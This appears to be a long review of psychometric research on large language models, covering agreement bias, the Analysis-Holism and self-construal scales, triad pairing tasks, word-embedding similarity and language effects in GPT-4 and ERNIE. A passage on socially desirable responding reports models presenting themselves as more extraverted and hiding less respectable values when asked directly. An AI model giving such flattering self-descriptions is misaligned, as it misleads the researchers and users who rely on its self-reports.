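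Adding models also helps, but it takes many of them. *GYROval* gives about 50 independent groups as the usual minimum for the standard corrections. With panels of 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5 percent false-positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent.

The human sample can mislead in the same way. Yuan, Che and colleagues (2024), in *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 44 questionnaires covering 84 psychological dimensions. They compared each ChatGPT score, G, with a human average, M, using

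t = (M − G) / (SD / √N)

where SD and N are the standard deviation and size of the human sample. This treats ChatGPT's score as an exact number with no uncertainty of its own. With 1,139 people, a gap of only 0.06 standard deviations is enough for significance, so it is no surprise that ChatGPT differed "significantly" from people on most dimensions. Some of the gaps are large all the same. Dividing t by √N recovers the gap in standard deviations, and for self-control it comes to about 2.1.

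### Could agreement alone explain the scores?

GPT-3.5 averaged 6.98 out of 7 on the independence part of the self-construal questionnaire, so it answered "strongly agree" to nearly every item. It also scored far above the norm on interdependence. People can score high on both, but GPT-3.5 also scored higher than GPT-4 on all four measures, including independence, which the theory associates with analytic thinking. A general tendency to give high ratings is more likely to produce this pattern than a holistic style is.

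A respondent who answers 6 to every statement would score 6.0 on both independence and interdependence under SPARQTools' *Self Construal Scale* (2022), which has no reverse-scored items. On the AHS, the same answers would give a score of 5.0, close to GPT-4's actual score of 5.01.

That match is partly luck. GPT-4 averaged only about 5.1 on the SCS, and a respondent who answered 5.1 to everything would score about 4.6 on the AHS, below the human norm. People also agree with many of these statements, so a fairer comparison is with someone who rates every statement a little higher than the average person does. Raising every answer by s points raises both SCS scores by s, but the AHS score by only s/2, because six of the AHS statements are reversed.

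Averaged over the two halves of the SCS, GPT-3.5 scored 1.65 points above the norm and GPT-4 scored 0.37 points above it. If a general tendency to agree caused these differences, the AHS scores should be about 0.82 and 0.18 points above the norm. The actual differences were 0.48 and 0.14.

Sühr and colleagues provide a separate estimate of the tendency, from the same two model families. They used a 50-item personality test with a 5-point scale, on which some items describe a trait and others its opposite. A consistent person who agrees with being extraverted disagrees with being introverted. The models often agreed with both. The researchers reversed the answers to the opposite items and defined "agree bias" as

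agree bias = average on ordinary items − average on reversed items

A respondent who always chose 5 would have a bias of 5 − 1 = 4. The average bias among more than a million people was close to zero. GPT-3.5 had a bias of 1.5. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, which was higher than that of 89 percent of people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An agree bias of 1.5 means that the model rated each statement about 0.75 points too high, because the bias counts once in the ordinary items and once more in the reversed ones. Stretched from a 5-point to a 7-point scale, that becomes about 1.1 points, and the AHS score should rise by half of it. The two estimates look like this beside the actual results:

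| AHS points above the human norm | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from agreement on the SCS | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Expected from agreement on the personality test | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Observed | 0.48 | 0.14 |

In every case, agreement alone predicts a larger rise than the one that occurred. This arithmetic is rough, since the human norms come from different samples, the model versions may not match, and GPT-3.5 may have rated the SCS statements highly because they are flattering. The AHS scores can be explained without a holistic style, though this doesn't prove that agreement produced them.

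The AHS's subscale scores could help settle this, because a tendency to agree lowers the score for change and raises the others. But Jin and colleagues' table gives only the total. GPT-3.5's high DSS score is harder to judge, because the DSS's reversed items cancel some of the effect of agreement.

### How common is the bias in other models?

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk. Their method separates what a respondent believes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. If F is the average answer to ordinary items, R is the average answer to opposite items before any reversing, and m is the midpoint of the scale, then

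trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's answers on a 7-point scale average 5.6 on the ordinary items and 4.6 on the opposite ones. Its trait score is 4.5 and its bias is 1.1. The AHS has 18 ordinary items and 6 opposite ones, so the model's conventional score on it would be 5.05. That is 1.05 points above the midpoint of 4, and more than half of the difference would come from bias.

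On personality tests, people who agree more with items describing a trait tend to agree less with items describing its opposite. For the five traits that Meyer and colleagues examined, the correlations between the two kinds of item were between −0.69 and −0.82 across people. Across the models they were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

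The bias was weaker in proprietary models, which companies run on their own servers, than in open-weight models, which anyone can download. It averaged 0.23 and 0.48 respectively on the researchers' index, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary group included Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the problem had not disappeared by spring 2026.

Meyer and colleagues studied differences between models, so their percentages don't measure how much of any one model's score is bias. They also didn't test thinking styles. But their results suggest that if somebody ranks models from analytic to holistic on a questionnaire with few reversed items, much of the ranking will reflect how each model uses the scale.

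Their correction is hard to apply to the existing questionnaires. The SCS has no reversed items, so there is nothing to subtract. The AHS has six, but five are about change, so the formula would compare a model's answers about change with its answers about everything else. The balanced scale that Lux and colleagues built is better suited to this correction.

Researchers also can't rely on a high Cronbach's alpha, because a steady bias makes answers consistent even if the model has no underlying trait. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, Meyer and colleagues found alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 for the models, which psychologists would normally consider excellent. On balanced questionnaires, the items hardly correlated and some alphas were negative. This weakens an argument in *MindShift* (2025), which gave models the MMPI, a long clinical inventory, and cited robust alphas as part of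 the evidence that the test is valid for them.

One advantage of the MMPI over the AHS, the DSS and the SCS is its built-in check for respondents who agree with everything. The check flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered yes to 96 percent of the items, and the researchers excluded that model.

Meyer and colleagues found some models biased towards low numbers and others towards high ones, so chatbots don't simply tend to agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested for this tendency and found that models tended to say no instead. He gave five models questions about legal texts in several forms. A neutral question might ask whether a clause is valid or void, while the others asked whether it is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, and whether the model disagrees.

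When the neutral English question was reworded as a yes/no question, the models chose the second option, now "no", 31 to 203 percent more often, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, the count rose from 1,265 to 2,145. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. The models seem to have been biased towards the word itself. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

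His questions have right answers and allow only one word, so answering them is very different from rating a statement about oneself from 1 to 7. Sühr and colleagues' rating-scale results are more relevant for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For any other model, the direction of the bias needs to be measured on the specific questionnaire being used.

### Answers that make a good impression

A respondent can also distort a questionnaire by choosing the answers that make them look best, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Reversed items don't detect it, because someone who wants to seem calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", and those answers look consistent.

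*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes work by Salecha and others in which models presented themselves as more extraverted and less neurotic than they otherwise would. It also cites evidence that models avoid claiming less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but reveal them when asked indirectly. Yuan and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored higher than people on a measure of social desirability.

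In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how large the effect can be. They wrote 50 imaginary characters with known personalities and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fill in a personality test as each one. They asked for honest answers in one condition and for answers that would make a really good impression in the other.

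With ordinary rating scales, every model shifted significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits, for a total of 45 shifts. The researchers then grouped the same statements into pairs of about equal desirability and asked the models which statement in each pair fitted the character better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, but the paired format recovered the characters' intended personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 30 pairs yield half as many answers as 60 separate statements.

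The models were told to impress, so this experiment shows how easily their ratings can change, not how much they flatter themselves unprompted. It is still relevant to the thinking-style questionnaires, which also contain appealing statements. "It is more desirable to take the middle ground than go to extremes" is a holistic statement on the AHS, but it also sounds like something a careful, agreeable assistant would say. Both halves of the SCS contain attractive statements too, about being unique in one half and respecting people in the other.

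A matched version of the AHS would pair each holistic statement with an equally appealing analytic one. These pairs would be difficult to write. Okada and colleagues warn that desirability depends on culture, so statements that Americans find equally appealing might not be equally appealing to Koreans. If people with different thinking styles differ partly in which ideas they find appealing, matching the statements on appeal would remove some of what the test is supposed to measure.

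### Descriptions of the self

Other researchers have asked chatbots about the self in different ways and got conflicting results. Yuan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's self-construal with published averages for 29 countries and concluded that it was interdependent. They report its rank as 100 percent for independence and 36.67 percent for interdependence. Given their conclusion, 100 percent must mean the lowest rank, which puts ChatGPT last of 30 on independence and eleventh on interdependence. But in a study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored almost the maximum for independence.

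Two studies of the same generation of OpenAI models placed them at opposite ends of the same trait, and the reason is unclear. One team compared the models with individuals and the other with national averages. Yuan and colleagues also began each questionnaire with "If you are an ordinary individual in society", and when ChatGPT didn't give a usable score, they changed the question until it did. Their result may therefore show how ChatGPT describes an ordinary person.

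In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues deliberately asked OpenAI's GPT about an average person. They adapted a classic exercise in which people complete sentences beginning "I am". Westerners tend to name personal qualities ("I am hard-working"), while people in many other societies more often mention roles and relationships. The researchers prompted GPT 1,100 times to "List 10 specific ways that an average person may choose to identify themselves". It mostly listed personal qualities, much as a Westerner would. Most of the world's people aren't Westerners, so this is a fair criticism of how GPT describes people in general.

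This result is weaker evidence about GPT's own style, because the human participants described themselves, while GPT guessed how somebody else would answer. The prompt was in English and named no country, so a reader might reasonably have pictured an English speaker. All 1,100 runs also used the same prompt, so they don't show whether different wording would change the result.

Naming a country changes the descriptions modestly. Luo, Du and Qiu, in *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being someone from each of 73 countries and regions and to write ten "I am" statements. GPT-4 then judged which statements were social, meaning they mentioned things like family, occupation, religion or cultural heritage. The models tended to write fewer social statements for countries that score higher on a standard index of individualism, with correlations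 of −0.35 for GPT-3.5 and −0.37 for GPT-4.

In Luo and colleagues' country scores for GPT-4, the 20 most individualistic entries average about 33 percent social statements and the 20 least individualistic about 42 percent, a difference of less than one statement in a list of ten. The original theory's main comparison, between Americans and East Asians, also gives mixed results. When GPT-4 answered as an American, 36 percent of its statements were social, compared with 41 percent as a Chinese person and 47 percent as a South Korean, but only 25 percent as a Japanese person, one of the lowest figures of all. GPT-3.5 gave a lower percentage for the United States than for any of the three East Asian countries.

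Human raters also coded GPT-4's statements, and the paper reports a stronger correlation of −0.52 for their ratings. The paper's scores for each country don't seem to match that figure. On the researchers' standardised scale, the 20 most individualistic entries average 0.02 and the 20 least individualistic average 0.08, but a correlation of −0.52 should put the two groups more than one standard deviation apart. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the weaker correlations are safer to use.

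Luo and colleagues suggest that GPT has probably developed a deep, general representation of how individualism relates to the self. But the sample statements seem closer to national stereotypes. The imaginary Swiss person loves cheese, chocolate and punctuality, and the Australian eats Vegemite for breakfast. Some of these stereotypes affect the score directly. For example, GPT-4 counted the Swiss person's love of yodelling as social because it was cultural heritage. A model that has learned national stereotypes could produce a modest correlation with individualism without any deeper understanding of how people in those countries see themselves.

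## Which two of three things do chatbots pair together?

In a triad task, the model pairs two of three things instead of choosing a number from 1 to 7, so a habit of agreeing or of choosing high numbers can't distort the result. In 2023 two teams gave this task to OpenAI's models and reached opposite conclusions. Jin and colleagues found that the models paired things by relation more often than people in most Chinese provinces, and called this holistic thinking. Atari and colleagues found that GPT paired things much as people in northern and western Europe do, and called this analytic thinking.

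### Two results from 2023

In a test by Jin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 made relational pairings, such as trains with tracks, 87 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 85 percent. These rates stayed high when the researchers changed the temperature or the prompts.

The measure is coarse because it scores only ten triads, each worth 10 percentage points. GPT-4's average of 0.85 and standard deviation of 0.05 are what you would get if it made 8 relational pairings in five runs and 9 in the other five. Going by Talhelm's earlier figures, a typical Chinese student would make 7 or 8 and a typical American student 6. GPT-4 therefore makes two or three more relational pairings than the American student, a gap large enough to take seriously. It makes only about one more than the Chinese student, and that difference could easily disappear with ten different triads.

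Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 triads, such as shampoo, hair and beard. They repeated this 1,100 times because ChatGPT had sometimes failed to give a valid answer in early trials. They then compared GPT's average with those of 31 human populations. Thirty of these had done the task on the website yourmorals.org, and researchers had interviewed the other, the Mapuche of South America, using a similar version. GPT's average was closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

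The triads were a follow-up to a much larger comparison. The World Values Survey asks people around the world about topics such as religion, family, trust and politics. Atari and colleagues compared answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations with 1,000 answers from GPT to each question. Across the 262 variables they kept, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

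They then measured how far this resemblance depends on culture. They gave each country a similarity score by correlating its population's average answers with GPT's across all the variables. Among the 49 countries with the necessary data, this score fell as cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity (0.70² = 0.49). Similarity correlated more strongly with human development and income per head, both at 0.85, so wealth might explain the pattern as well as culture does.

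Atari and colleagues describe GPT as psychologically "WEIRD", an acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In their abstract, they present the −0.70 as describing GPT's performance on cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey of values. The survey result makes a Western result on the triads less surprising, but it isn't evidence for one, because a model could have learned Western opinions about religion and still pair trains with tracks. GPT also didn't match any population perfectly, and it was an outlier from all the human groups on two of the statistical dimensions that summarise the survey.

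### What could explain the conflict

| | Jin and colleagues | Atari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | "GPT" |
| Triads | 20, including 10 fillers | 20 |
| Repetitions | 10 per condition | 1,100 |
| Question | Exact wording in a supplement | Which two are "most closely related" |
| Holistic answer | Pair by relation | Pair by relation |
| Human comparison | Averages for Chinese provinces | 31 populations, nearly all tested on one website |
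| Closest human groups | Above most Chinese provinces | Netherlands, Finland, Sweden, Ireland |

The two teams used the same coding rule, so a disagreement about what counts as holistic isn't the cause.

The two studies used different human comparison groups, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference in their results. If GPT had paired items relationally 85 percent of the time in both studies, and the triads were similar, then Dutch and Swedish volunteers would also have to do so about 85 percent of the time. American students do so about 60 percent of the time, so it's more likely that the models' answers or the triads differed between the studies.

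The choice of triads can greatly change a score. Given dog, bone and wolf, many people would pair the dog with the wolf because they are so alike. If an oyster replaced the wolf, the dog and the oyster would still be a correct categorical pair, since both are animals, but almost anyone would pair the dog with the bone. A test full of such weak categorical pairs would make every respondent look holistic. Both tests seem to derive from Talhelm's work, because Jin and colleagues cite his Chinese study for the task and Atari and colleagues thank him for sharing data. They may therefore share some triads, which would make the choice of triads a less likely cause of any difference between their results.

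The wording of the question might matter more. "Which two go together?" suggests things that people use or see together, like shampoo and hair, while "Which two are most similar?" suggests things of the same kind. Atari and colleagues used the phrase "most closely related", which falls somewhere between these. They had slightly rephrased the standard text so that GPT could answer it.

Their prompt also refers to "the following lists", which suggests that GPT received several triads at once, so its earlier answers could have influenced its later ones. If it happened to pair items by category in the first two triads, it might have kept doing so. Changing only which triad came first could then change the totals considerably.

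Careless answers also look Western. If a respondent chooses at random between the relational and the categorical pair, the expected score is 0.5, which is more analytic than the average American student. Let p be the share of relational pairings a model makes when it is answering properly, and g the share of its scored answers that are random. Then

expected score = (1 − g) × p + g/2

For guessing alone to lower a score from 0.85 to 0.60, though, GPT would have to guess about 71% of the time (g ≈ 0.71). GPT sometimes failed to give a valid answer, but nothing suggests that it guessed that often.

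The effect of the choice of model is harder to judge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by only 2 percentage points in the first study, or a fifth of one triad. Atari and colleagues call their model only "GPT" when they report their results. If it was one of those two models, the studies' results must differ because of how the teams asked the question. If it was an older model, the model itself could be responsible. The language of the question is a less likely explanation, since *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports almost identical triad scores for Chinese and English prompts.

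*A Multi-Factor Evaluation of Fidelity in LLM-Based Cross-Cultural Surrogates* reports a later experiment in which language models imitated 100 American and 100 Chinese participants on triads of this type. The researchers tried eight set-ups, varying how they phrased the prompt, whether they used one model or several, and whether they matched the models to the culture. Five set-ups reproduced the known difference between Americans and Chinese, one of them at close to its actual size, and three did not. Imitating a participant differs from answering for oneself, but if the set-up can determine whether a well-established difference appears, it could plausibly have determined the result in 2023.

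The averages the two teams reported don't show which of these explanations is right. An easy, direct test would be to give the same model both versions of the question with the same triads, one triad per conversation, and compare the answers item by item.

### How text can support either pairing

The statistical patterns in ordinary text support both kinds of pairing, which may be why closely related models can score at opposite ends of this test.

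Kacmajor, Klubička and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings*, distinguish two ways words can be related. Words are taxonomically related if they name things in the same category that share features, such as a river and a brook. They are thematically related if they occur in the same events and play complementary parts in them. In the triad task, taxonomic pairs are called categorical and thematic pairs are called relational. In text, thematically related words tend to occur near each other, while taxonomically related words tend to occur in the same positions. "London" and "Paris" can both fill the gap in "the government in ___ announced", even if they never appear in the same sentence.

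The triad of train, bus and tracks can show how each kind of evidence leads to a different answer. All the numbers here are invented. Imagine a collection of 100,000 short passages. "Train" appears in 1,000 of them, "bus" in 1,000 and "tracks" in 500. "Train" appears with "tracks" in 100 passages and with "bus" in 50. To allow for some words being more common than others, divide the number of shared passages by the number expected from chance:

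association = shared passages × 100,000 / (passages with first word × passages with second word)

Train and tracks appear together 100 × 100,000 / (1,000 × 500) = 20 times as often as chance would predict, and train and bus appear together 50 × 100,000 / (1,000 × 1,000) = 5 times as often. A program that used this measure would choose train and tracks, the relational pair.

Now ignore which words appear together and count how often each one fills the same gap:

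| Phrase | train | bus | tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "caught the ___" | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| "the ___ was late" | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| "repaired the ___" | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| "walked along the ___" | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Each column is a list of four numbers, called a vector. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. To calculate it, multiply the two columns row by row, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For train and bus,

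(30 × 40 + 40 × 30 + 10 × 10) / (√2,600 × √2,600) = 2,500 / 2,600 = 0.96

Train and tracks share only the phrase about repairs, and the result is 0.09. A program that used this measure on the same collection of text would choose the categorical pair.

A language model needs both kinds of knowledge. Knowing that trains and tracks occur together helps it continue "the train came off the". Kacmajor and colleagues point out that a language model's accuracy depends on learning this kind of dependency, and that knowing which words can replace each other matters more for tasks like paraphrasing. But that second kind of knowledge also helps prediction, because a model that has read a lot about late trains can use what it learned to predict text about late buses.

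Simpler programs differ in whether they capture thematic or taxonomic links. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 programs that sort the words of a document collection into topics. Programs that relied on which words occur together tended to produce thematic groups, such as coffee with mug. Those that also used representations from pretrained language models captured more taxonomic similarity, such as that between coffee and beer. Each program's leaning stayed roughly the same across nine collections of text, so it came largely from the method rather than from who wrote the documents.

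This complicates both explanations offered in 2023. Jin and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards holistic thinking because they learn global patterns across their data instead of analysing it logically. But learning patterns from text also produces categories, as the second calculation shows. Atari and colleagues think GPT gives Western answers probably because most of its training text is Western. That may be so, but Western texts about trains also mention tracks. Text from any culture contains evidence for both pairs, and the model's answer depends on which kind of evidence the question makes relevant.

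Some pairs are both thematic and taxonomic. Kacmajor and colleagues give doctor and nurse as an example of a thematic pair because the two have complementary roles in surgery, but they also belong to the same category, medical workers. A triad containing both would be hard to score.

### Cat, rat or meow?

Alone, the two results from 2023 might suggest that chatbots simply prefer either relations or categories. Studies of word similarity provide a check on this, because they use triads for purposes other than measuring cultural style.

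*CAT, RAT, MEOW* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models that anyone can download with human judgments on 2,539 triads. For each triad, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and the researchers took the majority's choice as the human answer. They fed each model the words one at a time, recorded its internal vectors, and checked which of the two options had the higher cosine similarity to the third word. They also asked the question in words to the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests.

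The best models agreed with the majority about as often as the average person does, 82 percent of the time. Even small models did well when judged by their internal vectors, but not by their written answers. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, matched the majority on 80 percent of triads by its vectors and 44 percent by its answers. A small model's triad score may therefore reflect difficulty answering the question as much as any preference.

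Linhardt and colleagues give examples where people and models disagreed. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but in the vectors of every model without instruction tuning, "cat" was closer to "rat". People put "dryer" with "lint" and "surfboard" with "pier", while the models put "dryer" with "dishwasher" and "surfboard" with "toothbrush". The researchers suggest that people sometimes group words by association where models more often group them by type, but warn that a few examples can't support a strong conclusion.

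That caution is justified. The researchers chose the examples for strong agreement among people and complete agreement among the models, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. Using vectors also biases the results towards one outcome, because cosine similarity resembles the second of the two train calculations more than the first. And a surfboard and a toothbrush are hardly the same type of thing. The models can also make associative choices when the alternative is bad enough. For example, the vectors of all the instruction-tuned models paired "prism" with "refraction" when the other option was "mentality".

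The models also leaned towards categories when Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, asked for typed answers. They asked three models which of two objects was most similar to a third, using 46 roughly spherical objects, some fruit or vegetables and the rest manufactured. With no further instruction, the models' choices matched those of people judging by kind (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79) better than those of people judging by size (0.50 to 0.57). Telling a model whether to judge by kind or size made it more accurate at both. The experiment shows that these models lean towards kind over size when asked what is "most similar", but it doesn't show that they prefer categories to relations.

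Instruction tuning may strengthen the leaning toward pairing by category. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), much the same team collected 35,000 triad judgments from each of 77 models. The instruction-tuned models matched human judgments better, and their answers placed members of the same category closer together. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both instruction-tuned, so their high relational scores in 2023 are more easily explained by a question that favoured relational pairs, or a list in which those pairs were unusually strong, than by a general property of chatbots.

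### Do a model's concepts agree across tasks?

Calling a model holistic or analytic because of its triads assumes that the same organisation of concepts would show up if someone asked in another way. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested a version of this assumption with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They measured how similar the 30 things seemed to people and to models in three ways:

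- Features: listing properties such as "has a blade", then checking which of the 30 things have each one.
- Triads: choosing which of two things is more similar in meaning to a third.
- Ratings: scoring the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

From each task they made a map on which similar things lie close together. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled one map to fit another as closely as possible, and measured the fit as

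fit = 1 − (squared distances left over / total squared distances)

A fit of 1 means that the two maps have the same shape. These are the results for people and for GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triads | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triads and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

The human maps agreed well even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgian students and the other two sets of answers came from Americans working online. GPT-3's maps agreed less, although they all came from one model. Suresh and colleagues concluded that a model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. A transformer, the type of network these models use, computes the representation of each word from the words around it, so changing the question can change how the model represents the things it is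 comparing.

Much of the disagreement comes from the ratings. GPT-3's features and triads matched each other as well as people's triads and ratings did, and both resembled the human maps fairly closely, but its ratings matched neither its features nor its triads. On questionnaires, models often use numerical scales in ways that have little to do with the content, so part of GPT-3's apparent incoherence may be difficulty with the 1-to-7 scale. The human maps also had an advantage because each one pooled several people's answers, which evens out individual quirks.

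Other models made plainer mistakes. Two of Google's FLAN models judged a shovel to be more like an alligator than like a spanner. Asking models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to the human ones, but made only some models more consistent from task to task.

Later work found more stability. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Meta's LLaMA3-70B worked examples, then had it supply the word for each object from a description. They varied the examples and compared the model's internal vectors for the objects each time. The pattern of similarities among the objects after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. They concluded that models settle into a shared structure of concepts that doesn't depend on context.

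The two findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues varied the examples within one task and examined vectors inside a much newer model, while Suresh and colleagues varied the task and examined answers. A model's vectors could consistently place trains near both buses and tracks, each for a different reason, even if the model answers "which go together?" differently from "which are most similar?"

People's answers would shift with those questions too. Although their maps of tools and reptiles agreed across tasks, people who make relational pairings are hardly more likely than others to be holistic on other tests of cognitive style. So even a model with perfectly stable concepts could score 0.85 on the triads without explaining behaviour by the situation or expecting trends to reverse.

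## Does asking in Chinese make the answers more holistic?

Cultural psychologists usually test Chinese people in Chinese and Americans in English, so a difference between the groups could come from the language of the test as well as from culture. Bilingual people help separate these causes because they can take the same test in either language.

Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, gave triads to 43 European American students and 250 Chinese students, some at Beijing University and the rest at the University of Michigan. The Americans answered in English, and the researchers assigned each Chinese student at random to Chinese or English. A student's score was the number of relational pairings minus the number of categorical ones over ten triads, so it could run from −10 to 10. These were the averages for the Chinese students, leaving out 20 from Taiwan, most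 of whom took the test in English:

| Home and place of testing | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, tested in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Mainland China, tested in Michigan | 4.64 | −0.73 |
| Hong Kong, tested in Michigan | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore, tested in Michigan | 1.38 | −0.38 |

If every pairing was either relational or categorical, a score of 3.24 means about 66 percent were relational, and a score of 1.63 means about 58 percent were.

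Culture mattered even when the language was the same. When tested in English, the Americans clearly preferred categories, while the Chinese students in Michigan did not. Language also mattered for students from the mainland and Taiwan, who made more relational pairings in Chinese. Students from Hong Kong and Singapore showed no significant difference between languages. Skill in English doesn't seem to explain why the two groups differed, since their members in Michigan had similar scores on a standard English exam.

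Ji and colleagues suggest that the effect of language depends on how people learn English. Children in Hong Kong and Singapore start in kindergarten and often use English in daily life, so both languages may draw on one set of mental associations. Students in mainland China and Taiwan typically start after elementary school and rarely use English outside class, so each language may have its own associations. The structure of Chinese probably doesn't explain the effect, because it should also have affected the students from Hong Kong and Singapore.

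The contrast between the groups in this study is weaker than it first appears. The Singaporeans' scores differed by 1.76 points between languages, slightly more than the 1.61 points in Beijing, but only 21 Singaporeans took part, too few for a reliable comparison. The first study's triads also offered more relational pairings than categorical ones.

A second study fixed both problems. In it, 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong took the test in both languages, about two weeks apart, and each triad had exactly one relational and one categorical pairing. The Beijing students again made more relational pairings in Chinese, with an average shift of about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual shifts. The Hong Kong students showed no shift, and the difference between the two groups was significant.

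Either result in a chatbot would therefore have a human precedent. A model learns its languages together, as many people in Hong Kong do. But its Chinese and English texts come mostly from different people in different places, which is more like the mainland students' experience.

### GPT-4 and ERNIE in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that chatbots answer more holistically in Chinese than in English. They gave the same tests in both languages to a version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, they ran each test 100 times per language on each model and reset the model between runs.

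Four of the seven tests measured social orientation (independent or interdependent), and the other three measured cognitive style. The item counts below come from *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025), which later challenged the study.

| Test | Task | Answers in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Three collectivism questionnaires (21 items in all) | Rate statements about oneself and the group | More collectivist |
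| Overlapping circles | Choose a drawing for a relationship | More overlap |
| Attribution (12 vignettes) | Rate personality and circumstances as causes | More situational |
| Syllogisms (4 items) | Judge valid arguments with implausible conclusions | More often rejected |
| Expectation of change (4 items) | Estimate the chance of a future event | Higher estimates |

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* quotes one collectivism item, "I respect decisions made by my group". In one syllogism, all things made of plants are healthy and cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. One question about change is how likely two fighting kindergarteners are to become lovers as adults. GPT's and ERNIE's answers moved in the same direction.

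The claim about holistic thinking is based on the last three tests, which have only 20 items in total. None of the seven tests is a triad task or the Analysis-Holism Scale, so the results can't directly confirm or contradict the earlier findings about GPT-4 on those measures. They can show whether GPT-4 was more holistic in Chinese than in English, but not whether it was holistic compared with people.

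Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards come from research on people, whose answers vary much more than repeated runs of one model. Even a tiny shift in a model's answers can therefore count as large, especially at temperature 0, the setting Sun and Wang report for this study. Judging whether a user would notice the shift requires knowing its size in scale points.

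A hundred runs also can't make up for having few items. Suppose a translator's word choice makes the conclusion of one syllogism sound more absurd in Chinese. The model may then reject it every time, and with four syllogisms its acceptance rate drops by 25 percentage points. As an example of how easily this can happen, Ji and colleagues note that Chinese has two words for "pride", one with usually negative connotations and one with only positive ones. Researchers often check a translation by having someone translate it back, but both words come back as "pride", so the check would miss the difference.

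A habit of agreeing more in Chinese could raise the scores on the collectivism questionnaires, and a habit of choosing higher numbers could raise the estimates of change. But a model that agrees more readily in Chinese should accept more syllogisms, and these models accepted fewer. The attribution task compares ratings of personality with ratings of circumstances, so adding the same amount to every rating would not change the result. No single response habit explains all the results. Separate flaws in separate tests could still explain them, but every flaw would have to bias the results in the direction the theory predicts.

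### Hedged answers, slogans and an imaginary Chinese person

Lu and colleagues also found that the models, when asked in Chinese, more often replied that the answer depended on the situation and more often gave a range of scores instead of one number. The researchers count both as signs of holistic thinking.

This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on where the model places itself on a scale. But the model might just follow instructions less strictly in Chinese, which would also lead it to give more ranges when asked for a single number. Researchers could test this by giving it formatting rules unrelated to culture, such as answering in capital letters or in exactly five words (or a Chinese equivalent), and counting how often it breaks them in each language.

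To see whether the shift affects practical advice, the team asked the models to choose advertising slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. GPT favoured "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" when asked in English and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance" when asked in Chinese. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) presents this as a sign that AI-generated content may subtly reinforce cultural norms.

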